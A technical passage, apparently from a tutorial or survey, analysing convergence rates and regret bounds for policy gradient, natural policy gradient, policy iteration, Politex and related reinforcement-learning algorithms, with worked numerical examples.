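This is online gradient descent at every state, with a step size proportional to how often the current policy visits that state. In the earlier two-state example, the uniform policy starting from state 1 spends three quarters of its discounted time there. The step size is therefore $1.5\alpha$ in state 1 and only $0.5\alpha$ in state 2, although the better action's advantage is about ten times larger in state 2.

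For softmax policies, the gradient has one more factor, the action's own probability:

$$\frac{\partial V^\pi(\mu)}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{d^\pi_\mu(s)}{1-\gamma}\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

A good action that the policy rarely takes therefore gains probability very slowly. Suppose an agent makes a single decision between two actions whose rewards differ by 1, and the better action starts with a probability of one in a million. With a step size of 1, NPG raises this probability to ½ in 14 updates, while softmax policy gradient takes about 500,000.

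### Where the regret argument breaks

The proof for online gradient descent divides each round's change in squared distance to the comparator by twice the step size. With a constant step size, the intermediate distances cancel in the sum over rounds. In ordinary policy gradient, the step size $\eta_t(s)$ varies, and each time it shrinks because the agent visits state $s$ less often, a positive remainder stays in the sum.

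Multiplying each round by $\eta_t(s)$ restores the cancellation, but the proof then bounds a sum in which each round's regret is weighted in proportion to the *current* policy's visits to $s$. The performance difference lemma requires the fixed weight $d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)$, and low regret under one weighting does not imply low regret under the other.

The problem is most severe when a weight is zero. For example, if every run starts in state 1, the earlier policy that plays L in state 1 and R in state 2 stays at a value of 0.2 forever. The learner in state 2 never moves because its step size is zero, and the learner in state 1 already plays the action with the higher Q-value.

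Projected Q-ascent replaces $\eta_t(s)$ with a constant $\eta$. From the same bad policy, with $\eta=1$, it reaches the optimal policy after six updates. The distances cancel at every state, and the proof can then apply the optimal policy's weights, so the $1/T$ bound for policy mirror descent covers projected Q-ascent. Xiao attributes the fast convergence to removing the visit frequencies.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Projected Policy Gradient for Any Constant Step Sizes*, compare projected policy gradient with projected Q-ascent and know of no way to extend the mirror descent proof to projected policy gradient. The ordinary gradient has the advantage that an agent can estimate it from its own runs, whereas projected Q-ascent also needs Q-values in states the policy never visits.

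### Gradient domination

A function has the gradient domination property if its distance from the optimum is at most a constant times some measure of its gradient. For policies, a suitable measure is the largest gain that the gradient predicts from switching to any other policy:

$$G(\pi)=\max_{\bar\pi}\sum_{s,a}\big(\bar\pi(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\frac{\partial V^\pi(\mu)}{\partial\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

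Agarwal and colleagues prove that

$$V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\le\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)}{d^\pi_\mu(s)}\,G(\pi)\le\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\,G(\pi),\qquad C=\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

The number $C$ is the mismatch coefficient, which appeared earlier with $\mu=\rho$. It is infinite if the optimal policy visits a state where no training run starts, and at most $S$ if training runs start uniformly over the states. The proof has four steps.

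1. The performance difference lemma writes the gap as an average of advantages over the optimal policy's states and actions. Replacing each advantage with the best one in its state, $M(s)=\max_aA^\pi(s,a)$, can only increase the average.
2. $M(s)$ is never negative, because the advantages average to zero under the policy. Replacing the weights $d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)$ with $d^\pi_\mu(s)$ therefore costs at most a factor equal to their largest ratio.
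3. The reweighted sum, divided by $1-\gamma$, is exactly $G(\pi)$, since the switch with the largest predicted gain is to the best-looking action in every state.
4. The first step of a run alone ensures that $d^\pi_\mu(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$, which gives the second inequality.

For the uniform policy in the two-state example, the gradient predicts a gain of 0.4, while the true gap is 0.675. The optimal policy visits state 2 twice as often as the uniform policy does, so the lemma bounds the gap by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

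Step 1 is necessary because the optimal policy's action can have a negative advantage, and reweighting negative terms could make the bound false. But the best-looking action may change in every round, so summing $G(\pi_t)$ gives a dynamic regret whose comparator can change freely, which ordinary regret bounds do not control. The proof needs another way to show that the gradient becomes small.

### Rates for projected policy gradient

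With fixed rewards, the value is one unchanging function, and its gradient changes by at most $L=2\gamma A/(1-\gamma)^3$ times the change in the policy. With a step size of $1/L$, each update raises the value by at least an amount proportional to the squared size of the projected gradient step. The total rise is limited, so at least one of the first $T$ policies has a gradient of order $1/\sqrt T$ in the directions open to it. Gradient domination turns this into a bound on the value gap. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best policy so far has error at most $\varepsilon$ after

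$$\frac{64\gamma SA\,C^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}$$

updates.

Xiao uses the same two facts but applies gradient domination at every update. Each update then shrinks the gap by an amount proportional to the gap's square, so the gap's reciprocal grows roughly linearly and the gap falls like $1/T$. With $\mu=\rho$, the bound becomes $128SAC^2/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon)$ updates, and it holds for the last policy.

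Liu and colleagues remove the limit on the step size. They first prove that one update improves each state by at least

$$\sum_a\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)A^{\pi_t}(s,a)\ge\frac{M(s)^2}{M(s)+(2+5A)/\eta_t(s)}.$$

If training runs can start in every state, $\eta_t(s)$ is at least $\alpha\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest starting probability. Every state therefore keeps improving at some minimum speed. With $\mu=\rho$ and any constant step size, the gap after $T$ updates is at most

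$$\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2T}\Big(1+\frac{2+5A}{\alpha\mu_{\min}}\Big).$$

For large steps, this is at most twice $C/((1-\gamma)^2T)$, which is NPG's bound multiplied by $C$. Liu and colleagues also prove that the method reaches an exactly optimal policy after finitely many updates.

The table assumes $\gamma=0.9$, 10 actions, 100 equally likely starting states and $C=20$.

| Guarantee for error 0.1 | Step size | Updates |
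|---|---|---|
| Projected policy gradient, Agarwal and colleagues | 0.00006 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Projected policy gradient, Xiao | 0.00006 | 5.1 × 10¹³ |
| Projected policy gradient, Liu and colleagues | 0.00006 | 1.9 × 10¹² |
| Projected policy gradient, Liu and colleagues | 5,200 | 40,000 |
| NPG | at least 0.23 | 2,000 |

Much of the improvement comes from better proofs, since the first three rows describe the same algorithm with the same step size. In the fourth row, the steps are so large that the update is close to the greedy step of policy iteration.

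*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that projected policy gradient also converges without a discount factor, again under full coverage (training runs can start in every state).

### Why some dependence on coverage is unavoidable

Agarwal and colleagues show that a small gradient alone does not guarantee a near-optimal value. Their example is a chain of $H+2$ states with $\gamma=H/(H+1)$, where every run starts at one end and the only reward is at the other. Each state has four actions, and the policy takes the onward action with probability below ¼. The gradient is then at most $3^{-H/4}$ for large $H$, while the value is at least about $H/8$ below the optimum. With $H=1{,}000$, the gradient is below $10^{-119}$ and the gap is at least 125.

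The same bound holds for the second derivatives, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions don't help either. This doesn't contradict the upper bounds, because $C$ is infinite when all runs start in one state.

The result applies to guarantees based on the size of the gradient, and the chain is not hard for every algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues note that algorithms designed to explore need only a polynomial amount of data, and the guarantee for NPG with exact advantages doesn't depend on $C$. Starting training from a broad $\mu$ also helps, even if only performance under $\rho$ matters, but it requires a way to place the agent in the states $\mu$ covers.

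### Softmax policies converge, but possibly very slowly

Gradient domination does not immediately carry over to softmax policies. Their gradient is $\pi(a\mid s)$ times the direct gradient, so it is close to zero at any nearly deterministic policy, even a bad one.

Agarwal and colleagues still prove that softmax policy gradient converges to the optimal value from every state, provided that $\mu$ is positive everywhere and the step size is at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$. At these step sizes the value never falls, so it has a limit. If that limit were not optimal, some action would keep a positive advantage while its probability went to zero. That action's parameter would eventually only rise, so other parameters would have to diverge. The proof shows that gradient ascent cannot produce this combination, but it does not give a convergence rate.

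Mei and colleagues later proved a $1/T$ rate, but their bound grows with $1/c^2$, where $c$ is the smallest probability that the algorithm ever gives to an optimal action. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show how small $c$ can become. They construct an MDP with at most three actions per state in which the algorithm needs at least

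$$\frac{c_1}{\alpha}\,S^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average gap down to 0.07, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. (Their rewards range from −1 to 1, so the equivalent gap for rewards between 0 and 1 is 0.035.) The number of updates is doubly exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$. Neither noise nor poor coverage causes this, since the gradients are exact, the initial policy is uniform and runs start uniformly over all states.

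The MDP contains a chain of states whose length is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. In state $s$, the optimal action gives no immediate reward and leads towards state $s-1$. A safe action ends the run with a reward of about half the optimal total. A risky action gives slightly less reward than the safe action but has a small chance of leading towards state $s-2$.

1. Until the agent has learned to act well in state $s-2$, the optimal action in state $s$ looks bad. If this takes $t$ updates, the action's probability falls to about $1/t$.
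2. Once state $s-2$ has improved, the gamble is slightly better than the safe action and gradually takes over. The optimal action becomes the best one after state $s-1$ improves, but by then it is too rare to gain much.
3. Eventually the safe action is almost as rare as the optimal one, and both parameters are about $-\tfrac12\ln t$. The parameters in a state always sum to zero, so the gamble's parameter is about $\ln t$. The optimal action's probability is therefore about $e^{-1.5\ln t}=t^{-1.5}$.
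4. Raising a probability $p$ back to a substantial level takes a number of updates proportional to $1/p$, as in the single-decision example. State $s$ therefore needs about $t^{1.5}$ updates.

The exponent is multiplied by 1.5 every two states along the chain. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places later takes about 32,000 and the state ten places later takes about $6\times10^{22}$. NPG's polynomial bound holds on this MDP too, so the theorem proves a difference between the algorithms, which comparing upper bounds could not do.

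The theorem has little bearing on running times for practical problems. It requires $\gamma$ above 0.96, and the constants in the proof require more than $10^{46}$ states. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents it alongside the asymptotic convergence theorem.

### Keeping probabilities away from zero

One remedy is to penalise small probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues add a log barrier to the value and maximise

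$$V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu)+\frac{\lambda}{SA}\sum_{s,a}\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Suppose an action has a positive advantage and a probability below $1/A$. The value and barrier gradients then both increase its parameter, so the total gradient can be small only if the probability is close to $1/A$. If the gradient's length is at most $\lambda/(2SA)$, every action with a positive advantage has a probability of at least $1/(2A)$. The extra softmax factor can then no longer shrink a good action's gradient to nearly zero, and the value gap is at most $2\lambda C/(1-\gamma)$.

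With $\lambda=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2C)$, gradient ascent finds a policy with error $\varepsilon$ within $320S^2A^2C^2/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2)$ updates. This bound is polynomial in every quantity, but in the table's example it is $1.3\times10^{19}$ updates.

The more common entropy bonus is weaker than the barrier because the barrier's penalty grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, while the entropy in a state stays between 0 and $\ln A$. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the entropy bonus gives a polynomial rate, and conjectured that it may not.

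*Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) proves a linear rate for the regularised problem, including for policies that use features instead of one parameter per state-action pair. Its central inequality bounds the gap by a constant times the *squared* gradient, so each update can remove a fixed fraction of the gap. But this constant depends on how widely the policy spreads its probability over the features, and grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic.

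## What does policy iteration look like as an online learning algorithm?

Classical policy iteration is mirror descent with an infinite step size at every state. It uses only the latest policy's Q-values, which makes it a very poor online learner. It still converges quickly when these values are exact, but if they contain errors, its policies can oscillate and stay far from optimal. Politex, a version of policy iteration with one Hedge learner per state, is more robust because it uses the sum of all past Q-value estimates.

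### An infinite step

With an infinite step size, the penalty for changing the policy no longer matters, so the update is the greedy step of policy iteration. Johnson and colleagues point out that this holds for every choice of penalty.

On the alternating sequence used earlier against follow-the-leader, such a learner also picks the wrong action in every round after the first, because it always plays the last round's best action. Its regret is therefore about $T/2$, so regret bounds for arbitrary rewards can't explain why policy iteration works.

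It works because the Q-values all come from the same MDP. Let $e_k$ be the largest gap between $V^{\pi^\star}$ and $V^{\pi_k}$ over all states.

1. The optimal action in state $s$ has a Q-value under $\pi_k$ of at least $V^{\pi^\star}(s)-\gamma e_k$, since the flaws of $\pi_k$ only matter from the next step onward. The highest Q-value in $s$ is at least as large.
2. The new policy takes the action with the highest Q-value at every step. By the performance difference lemma, this is at least as good as taking it once and then returning to $\pi_k$, so $V^{\pi_{k+1}}(s)\ge\max_aQ^{\pi_k}(s,a)$.

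Together these give $e_{k+1}\le\gamma e_k$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the gap falls from at most 10 to at most 0.1 in 44 iterations.

### How errors build up

Now suppose that every estimated Q-value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The action that looks best can then be worse than the true best action by up to $2\varepsilon$. The new policy may repeat this mistake at every step of a run, which costs up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so

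$$e_{k+1}\le\gamma e_k+\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{and in the limit}\qquad e_k\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The lecture notes *Approximate Policy Iteration* give a similar classical bound for errors in the state values, also with $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator.

A small example shows that the gap can be this large. At every step, an agent chooses which of two rooms to be in next. Changing rooms earns 1 and staying earns 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy changes rooms every time and has value 10. Suppose the current policy always chooses the left room.

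| Current room | Next room | True Q-value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Right | Left | 1 | 0.94 |
| Right | Right | 0.9 | 0.96 |

The greedy policy for these estimates always chooses the right-hand room. If the mirror-image errors occur under that policy, the next policy goes back to always choosing the left-hand room, and policy iteration alternates between the two forever. Each policy earns at most a single reward of 1, although no estimate is off by more than 0.06. Putting off a change of rooms by one step lowers the return by only 0.1, so a small error can hide the loss, but the agent keeps putting it off. As the errors shrink towards 0.05, the bound approaches 10, which equals the gap for an agent that starts in the room it never leaves.

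The lecture notes *From API to Politex* state a theorem of this kind for least-squares policy iteration, which fits Q-values as weighted sums of given features. For some problems, every policy it produces has a gap of at least a constant times $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, even with unlimited data, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest approximation error the features allow. The algorithm again alternates between two policies.

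### Politex

Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019), in *POLITEX*, divide learning into phases. In each phase, the agent follows one policy $\pi_k$ for $m$ steps and uses the data to compute an estimate $\hat Q_k$ of its Q-values. The next policy is a softmax of the sum of all estimates so far:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^k\hat Q_i(s,a)\Big).$$

Policy iteration can be turned into an online learning algorithm by running Hedge at every state, with the estimated Q-values as rewards. This extends the MDP-E algorithm of Even-Dar and colleagues to agents that don't know the model and have to estimate values.

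Summing the estimates solves the two-room problem. For an agent in the left room, the estimate for choosing right is 1.9 higher than for choosing left under the "always left" policy, and 0.02 lower under "always right". When the estimates are summed over both policies, changing rooms comes out 1.88 higher than staying, and the same is true in the other room. Even follow-the-leader would find the best policy here after two updates.

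Politex, too, becomes follow-the-leader as $\eta$ goes to infinity. *From API to Politex* instead gives ordinary policy iteration as the limit, which holds only for a single update from a fixed policy. With a finite $\eta$, the current policy depends on all past estimates, and an infinite step removes that dependence.

For discounted problems, *From API to Politex* shows that errors have a smaller effect on Politex. Replacing the true Q-values with estimates in the performance difference lemma changes each action's value by at most $\varepsilon$. The change affects both the comparator's action and the learner's, so the average gap over $N$ policies is at most

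$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{2N}},$$

where the second term is Hedge's regret. With errors of 0.06, the first term is 1.2 in the two-room problem. The disadvantage is slow convergence. Reducing the second term to 0.1 takes about 350,000 updates, even with only two actions.

### How past errors average out

The bound above assumes that all errors point in the worst direction. Random errors do much less harm, because the softmax depends only on totals:

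$$\ln\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{k+1}(b\mid s)}=\eta\sum_{i=1}^k\big(\hat Q_i(s,a)-\hat Q_i(s,b)\big).$$

Suppose action $a$ is better than $b$ by 0.01, and the estimated difference has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Policy iteration picks the wrong action about 46% of the time, however long it runs. After 10,000 rounds, the sum in the formula is about 100, with a standard deviation of only 10, so Politex almost certainly favours the right action.

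The same holds for any algorithm that maximises the latest estimate minus a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy, since this update is equivalent to taking the softmax of the sum of all estimates so far. But averaging does not remove systematic errors, such as those caused by features that can't represent the true values.

### The regret of Politex

Like Even-Dar and colleagues, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues analyse an agent that acts in one long run without discounting. Q-values are again measured relative to the policy's long-run average reward, $J^\pi$. Over $N$ phases of $m$ steps each, or $T=Nm$ steps in total, the regret is $\sum_t(J^{\pi^\star}-r_t)$, where $r_t$ is the reward the agent receives at step $t$.

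Lazić, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration*, use nearly the same decomposition as the original paper but get a better bound. They first separate the quality of the policies from luck:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big(J^{\pi^\star}-r_t\big)=m\sum_{k=1}^N\big(J^{\pi^\star}-J^{\pi_k}\big)+\sum_{k=1}^N\;\sum_{t\text{ in phase }k}\big(J^{\pi_k}-r_t\big).$$

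The last sum is the gap between long-run and realised reward. The performance difference lemma then applies to each policy's shortfall. Write $Q(s,\pi)$ for the average of $Q(s,a)$ under $\pi$'s action probabilities, and $d^\star$ for the comparator's long-run state distribution. Adding and subtracting the estimates gives

$$J^{\pi^\star}-J^{\pi_k}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\star}\Big[\underbrace{Q^{\pi_k}(s,\pi^\star)-\hat Q_k(s,\pi^\star)}_{\text{error, comparator's actions}}+\underbrace{\hat Q_k(s,\pi_k)-Q^{\pi_k}(s,\pi_k)}_{\text{error, learner's actions}}+\underbrace{\hat Q_k(s,\pi^\star)-\hat Q_k(s,\pi_k)}_{\text{mirror descent regret}}\Big].$$

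Hedge's bound limits the mirror descent regret at a state to $B\sqrt{N\ln A/2}$ over $N$ phases if the estimates there have range $B$. Each phase lasts $m$ steps, so the contribution is of order $m\sqrt N=\sqrt{mT}$. The two papers differ in how they bound everything else. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Part of the regret | Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | Lazić and colleagues |
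|---|---|---|
| Error under the comparator's actions | $T/\sqrt m$ | $\sqrt{mT}$ |
| Error under the learner's actions | $T/\sqrt m$ | $\sqrt{mT}$ |
| Mirror descent regret | $\sqrt{mT}$ | $\sqrt{mT}$ |
| Long-run minus realised reward | $T/\sqrt m$ | $\sqrt T$ |

In the original analysis, longer phases reduce the estimation error but give the learners fewer updates. The best compromise is $m=\sqrt T$, which gives regret of order $T^{3/4}$. Lazić and colleagues avoid this trade-off with phases whose length grows only logarithmically with $T$, so the regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. Over a million steps, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

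The original proof bounds the estimation error in each phase separately and adds up the bounds, as if every error had the same sign. Lazić and colleagues instead bound the error of the average of all estimates, in which independent noise cancels. If each of 10,000 phases has a random error of size 0.1, the separate bounds add up to 1,000, but the errors typically add up to about 10. The errors still cancel when the policy changes between phases, because the agent fixes $\pi_k$ before it collects the data for phase $k$.

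The other change concerns the realised rewards. At the start of each phase, the agent's state still reflects the previous policy, and the original proof allows for a fresh deviation each time. Lazić and colleagues use the fact that Hedge changes the policy by only order $1/\sqrt N$ per phase, so the state distribution is already close to the new policy's stationary distribution. These mismatches add up to order $\sqrt N$, and the remaining randomness in the rewards adds a term of order $\sqrt T$.

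### What the proof assumes

Both papers assume uniform mixing, a condition from Even-Dar and colleagues which requires that, under every policy, the effect of the starting state fades at or above a fixed minimum rate. The assumption fails if even one policy gets stuck in part of the state space.

The $\sqrt T$ result for concrete estimators also assumes that every policy's Q-values are exactly a weighted sum of $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$ of each state-action pair. The original paper allows an approximation error $\varepsilon_0$, which adds $2\varepsilon_0T$ to the regret. Under these assumptions, the bounds depend on the number of features instead of the number of states.

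The most restrictive assumption is feature excitation, which requires the data from every policy to cover every direction in feature space. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ must be at least some $\sigma^2>0$. With one state and two actions, each with its own feature, a policy that plays one action with probability 0.999 gives $\sigma^2=0.001$, so the factor $1/\sigma^2$ in the bound on the estimation error is 1,000. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that deterministic policies violate the assumption when every state-action pair has its own feature. Yet a learner that succeeds on such a problem usually moves towards a deterministic policy. Lazić and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions like these avoid the need to explore, and later versions of Politex add exploration explicitly.

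### One network instead of many

Politex only has to add up weight vectors when the value functions are linear, but with neural networks the agent has to store the network from every past phase and run all of them to choose an action. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues kept only the most recent networks when they tested Politex on the Atari game Ms Pacman. Politex scored higher than DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, but they ran each algorithm only three times.

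Lazić and colleagues instead train a single network $\bar Q_k$ to approximate the average of all past Q-values. The policy is then a softmax of $\eta k\bar Q_k$. After each phase, the agent adds its states, actions and observed returns to a replay buffer and continues training the network on old and new data together. Replay is used here to preserve the values of earlier policies in the network, as Hedge requires. This differs from its usual purpose, which is to break up correlations between consecutive observations.

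A network fitted to pooled data only approximately matches Politex, because it learns an average that gives more weight to the policies that visited a state-action pair more often, while Politex weights all policies equally.

The experiments used two simulated control tasks. In Cart-pole, the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart with one of five forces. In Ball-in-cup, it uses nine actions to swing a ball into a cup and receives a reward only while the ball is inside. Lazić and colleagues compared replay with three other versions of Politex, which stored all networks, sampled ten of them, or averaged their weights. They also tested MDPO, CPO and V-MPO, which limit the KL divergence between successive policies and train separate policy and value networks. Each algorithm ran 20 times per task, and the results are for its best learning rate.

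For the same number of phases, replay performed about as well as the leading alternatives. It was also fast, with the best score on Cart-pole after 30 minutes of training and the second best on Ball-in-cup after 200 minutes. Averaging the weights scored highest on Ball-in-cup but never came close to the optimum on Cart-pole. This inconsistency is unsurprising because two networks can compute the same function with very different weights.

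When the buffer could hold only 1% or 4% of the data, choosing samples in proportion to their squared prediction error worked better than choosing them uniformly, especially on Ball-in-cup. These results support replay as a practical shortcut, but they come from two small tasks and do not test whether averaging past values is the reason replay helps in general.

The advantage over policy iteration varied in other tests. On queueing networks with four and eight queues, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that Politex and a softmax version of least-squares policy iteration did equally well at their best learning rates, but policy iteration got worse at higher rates. *Model-Free Linear Quadratic Control via Reduction to Expert Prediction* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Lazic and Szepesvari, 2019) reports that a forerunner of Politex did far better than policy iteration at controlling linear systems with quadratic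 costs, though worse than a method that learns a model.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's 2002 paper, the source of the performance difference lemma, proposed another way to soften policy iteration. Conservative policy iteration mixes a little of the greedy policy $g_k$ into the current one:

$$\pi_{k+1}=(1-\alpha)\pi_k+\alpha g_k.$$

If $\alpha$ is small enough, the value rises when $g_k$ has a sufficiently positive average advantage over the states that $\pi_k$ visits. The algorithm stops when the best available average advantage falls below some small $\beta$. The gradient domination inequality for ordinary policy gradient then bounds the gap by $C\beta/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $C$ is the mismatch coefficient. Politex's bound does not include this coefficient, but it requires accurate estimates in the states the comparator visits.

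Conservative policy iteration averages greedy choices, whereas Politex averages the estimates before choosing. Each update of conservative policy iteration multiplies the weight of earlier choices by $1-\alpha$. In the earlier example with noisy estimates, the greedy choice is right 54% of the time, so the mixture's probability for the better action would hover around 0.54. Under Politex, that probability approaches 1. Conservative policy iteration therefore needs an accurate estimate before each update.

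Conservative policy iteration also has a storage problem, because its mixture contains every past greedy policy. The course notes *Approximate Dynamic Programming* describe it as caching policies and evaluating them with rollouts (simulated runs). According to Lazić and colleagues, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a widely used deep learning method, began as an approximation of conservative policy iteration that limits the KL divergence between successive policies.

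### Predicting the next Q-values

Politex prepares for arbitrary rewards, but its policies change slowly, so their Q-values do too. Hao, Lazic and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration*, exploit this with a predictive form of FTRL. Before choosing the next policy, the algorithm adds the latest estimate $\hat Q_k$ to the sum a second time, as a guess of $\hat Q_{k+1}$. Each state has its own learning rate, which is lower where past guesses were less accurate:

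$$\eta_k(s)\propto\Big(\sum_{i=1}^k\max_a\big|\hat Q_i(s,a)-\hat Q_{i-1}(s,a)\big|^2\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

The regret bound for this method has a positive term for wrong guesses and a negative term for changes in the policy. Under uniform mixing, Q-values can change a lot only if the policy does, so the two terms largely cancel. With exact values and an update after every step, the regret grows logarithmically with the number of updates, compared with $\sqrt N$ for Politex.

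With estimated values, the learners' contribution falls from $\sqrt{mT}$ to about $m$, so longer phases add less regret. Setting $m$ proportional to $T^{2/3}$ gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, or about 10,000 over a million steps, ignoring constants. This is better than the original Politex bound but worse than the $\sqrt T$ bound that Lazić and colleagues prove by averaging the estimation errors. Hao and colleagues still bound those errors one phase at a time.

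In the experiments, the adaptive learning rate sped up learning in most cases. It worked well on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent must take a small penalty at each step to reach a large reward. It helped less on a version of Cart-pole, possibly because what the agent learns in one state there already carries over to similar states.

### Agents that see only part of the state

In a partially observed problem, the agent observes only some of the relevant facts, like a robot whose camera can't see behind a wall. The best action can then depend on the entire history, which keeps growing. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* adapts Politex by treating the last $l$ actions and observations as the state, called a superstate. The agent estimates Q-values for superstates with temporal difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for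 the next step. It then applies the usual softmax to the summed estimates.

Superstates do not form an MDP, since older events can still carry information about the hidden state. The analysis therefore assumes filter stability, which means that if two agents start with different beliefs about the hidden state, each shared action and observation shrinks the difference between their beliefs to at most $1-\rho$ times its previous size. Forgetting everything older than $l$ steps then changes the beliefs by at most $(1-\rho)^l$.

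The error from this shortcut falls quickly with $l$, but the number of superstates also grows quickly. With $\rho=0.5$, $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the difference in optimal value is about 5 for $l=5$ and 0.19 for $l=10$. With two actions and two observations, there are 1,024 histories of length 5 and about a million of length 10. Features can keep the learning problem small, but they introduce some approximation error.

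The regret bound is of order $T^{3/4}\log T$, plus terms proportional to $T$ that come from the limits of the features and the forgotten history. As in the original Politex analysis, phases last about $\sqrt T$ steps and the proof bounds each phase's estimation error separately. The proof also requires every policy to give each action a probability of at least $\delta$, where $\delta A$ exceeds $(1-\rho)^l$. This condition becomes harder to meet as learning proceeds, because the softmax of a growing sum pushes the probabilities of worse actions towards zero.

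## What happens when the values are only estimated?

An agent without a model has to estimate values from data, often with far fewer parameters than there are state-action pairs. The regret argument still works, but the bound gains a term for the estimation error. This error matters in the states the comparator visits, but the data come from the states the agent visits. The guarantees therefore depend on how well the data cover the comparator's states and how well the policy class can represent the values there.

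### A regret lemma for any update direction

Agarwal and colleagues consider any update of the form $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta w_t$, wherever the direction $w_t$ comes from. They assume that $w_t$ has length at most $W$, and that $\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is $\beta$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the change in $\theta$. Let $\pi_1$ be uniform and let $\pi^\star$ be any comparator, optimal or not. Write $\mathbb{E}_\star$ for an average over the states and actions of $\pi^\star$, and define

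$$\mathrm{err}_t=\mathbb{E}_\star\big[A^{\pi_t}(s,a)-w_t\cdot\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_t(a\mid s)\big].$$

This error is zero for exact tabular NPG, where $w_t$ is the vector of advantages. The NPG regret lemma states that

$$\min_{t\le T}\big(V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^{\pi_t}(\rho)\big)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{\ln A}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta\beta W^2}{2}+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathrm{err}_t\Big).$$

The proof follows the one for Hedge.

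1. By smoothness, one update changes the log-probability of every action by at least its linear prediction minus a small allowance:
$$\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)}\ge\eta\,w_t\cdot\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_t(a\mid s)-\frac{\eta^2\beta W^2}{2}.$$

2. Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence from $\pi_t$ to $\pi^\star$, averaged over the comparator's states. Averaging the left side of step 1 over the comparator's states and actions gives exactly $D_t-D_{t+1}$.

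3. On the right side, $\mathbb{E}_\star[w_t\cdot\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_t]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_\star[A^{\pi_t}]-\mathrm{err}_t$. By the performance difference lemma, $\mathbb{E}_\star[A^{\pi_t}]$ is $1-\gamma$ times the value gap. Rearranging gives
$$(1-\gamma)\big(V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^{\pi_t}(\rho)\big)\le\frac{D_t-D_{t+1}}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\beta W^2}{2}+\mathrm{err}_t.$$

4. Summing over the rounds leaves at most $\ln A$ from the divergences, as for Hedge. Dividing by $T$ bounds the average gap, and the smallest gap is no larger.

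The lemma holds even for useless directions. If $w_t=0$ in every round, the policy never changes and the error term alone equals the gap, so the bound is trivial. To get a useful guarantee, we must also show that the errors are small.

### Sampling error, limited policies and distribution shift

A common restricted class is the log-linear policies, for which $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(s,a))$. Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a vector of $d$ known features with length at most $B$. Agarwal and colleagues analyse Q-NPG, a variant of NPG that fits the Q-values with a weighted sum of the features and uses the weights as the update direction. The loss of weights $w$ under a distribution $\upsilon$ of state-action pairs is

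$$L_t(w;\upsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\upsilon}\big[(Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)-w\cdot\phi(s,a))^2\big].$$

The data come from runs that start with a state-action pair drawn from a distribution $\nu$ and then follow $\pi_t$. Let $d_t$ be the resulting distribution of pairs, and $w_t^\star$ the best weights under $d_t$ with length at most $W$. The error splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{err}_t=\mathbb{E}_\star\big[A^{\pi_t}-w_t^\star\cdot\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_t\big]+\mathbb{E}_\star\big[(w_t^\star-w_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_t\big].$$

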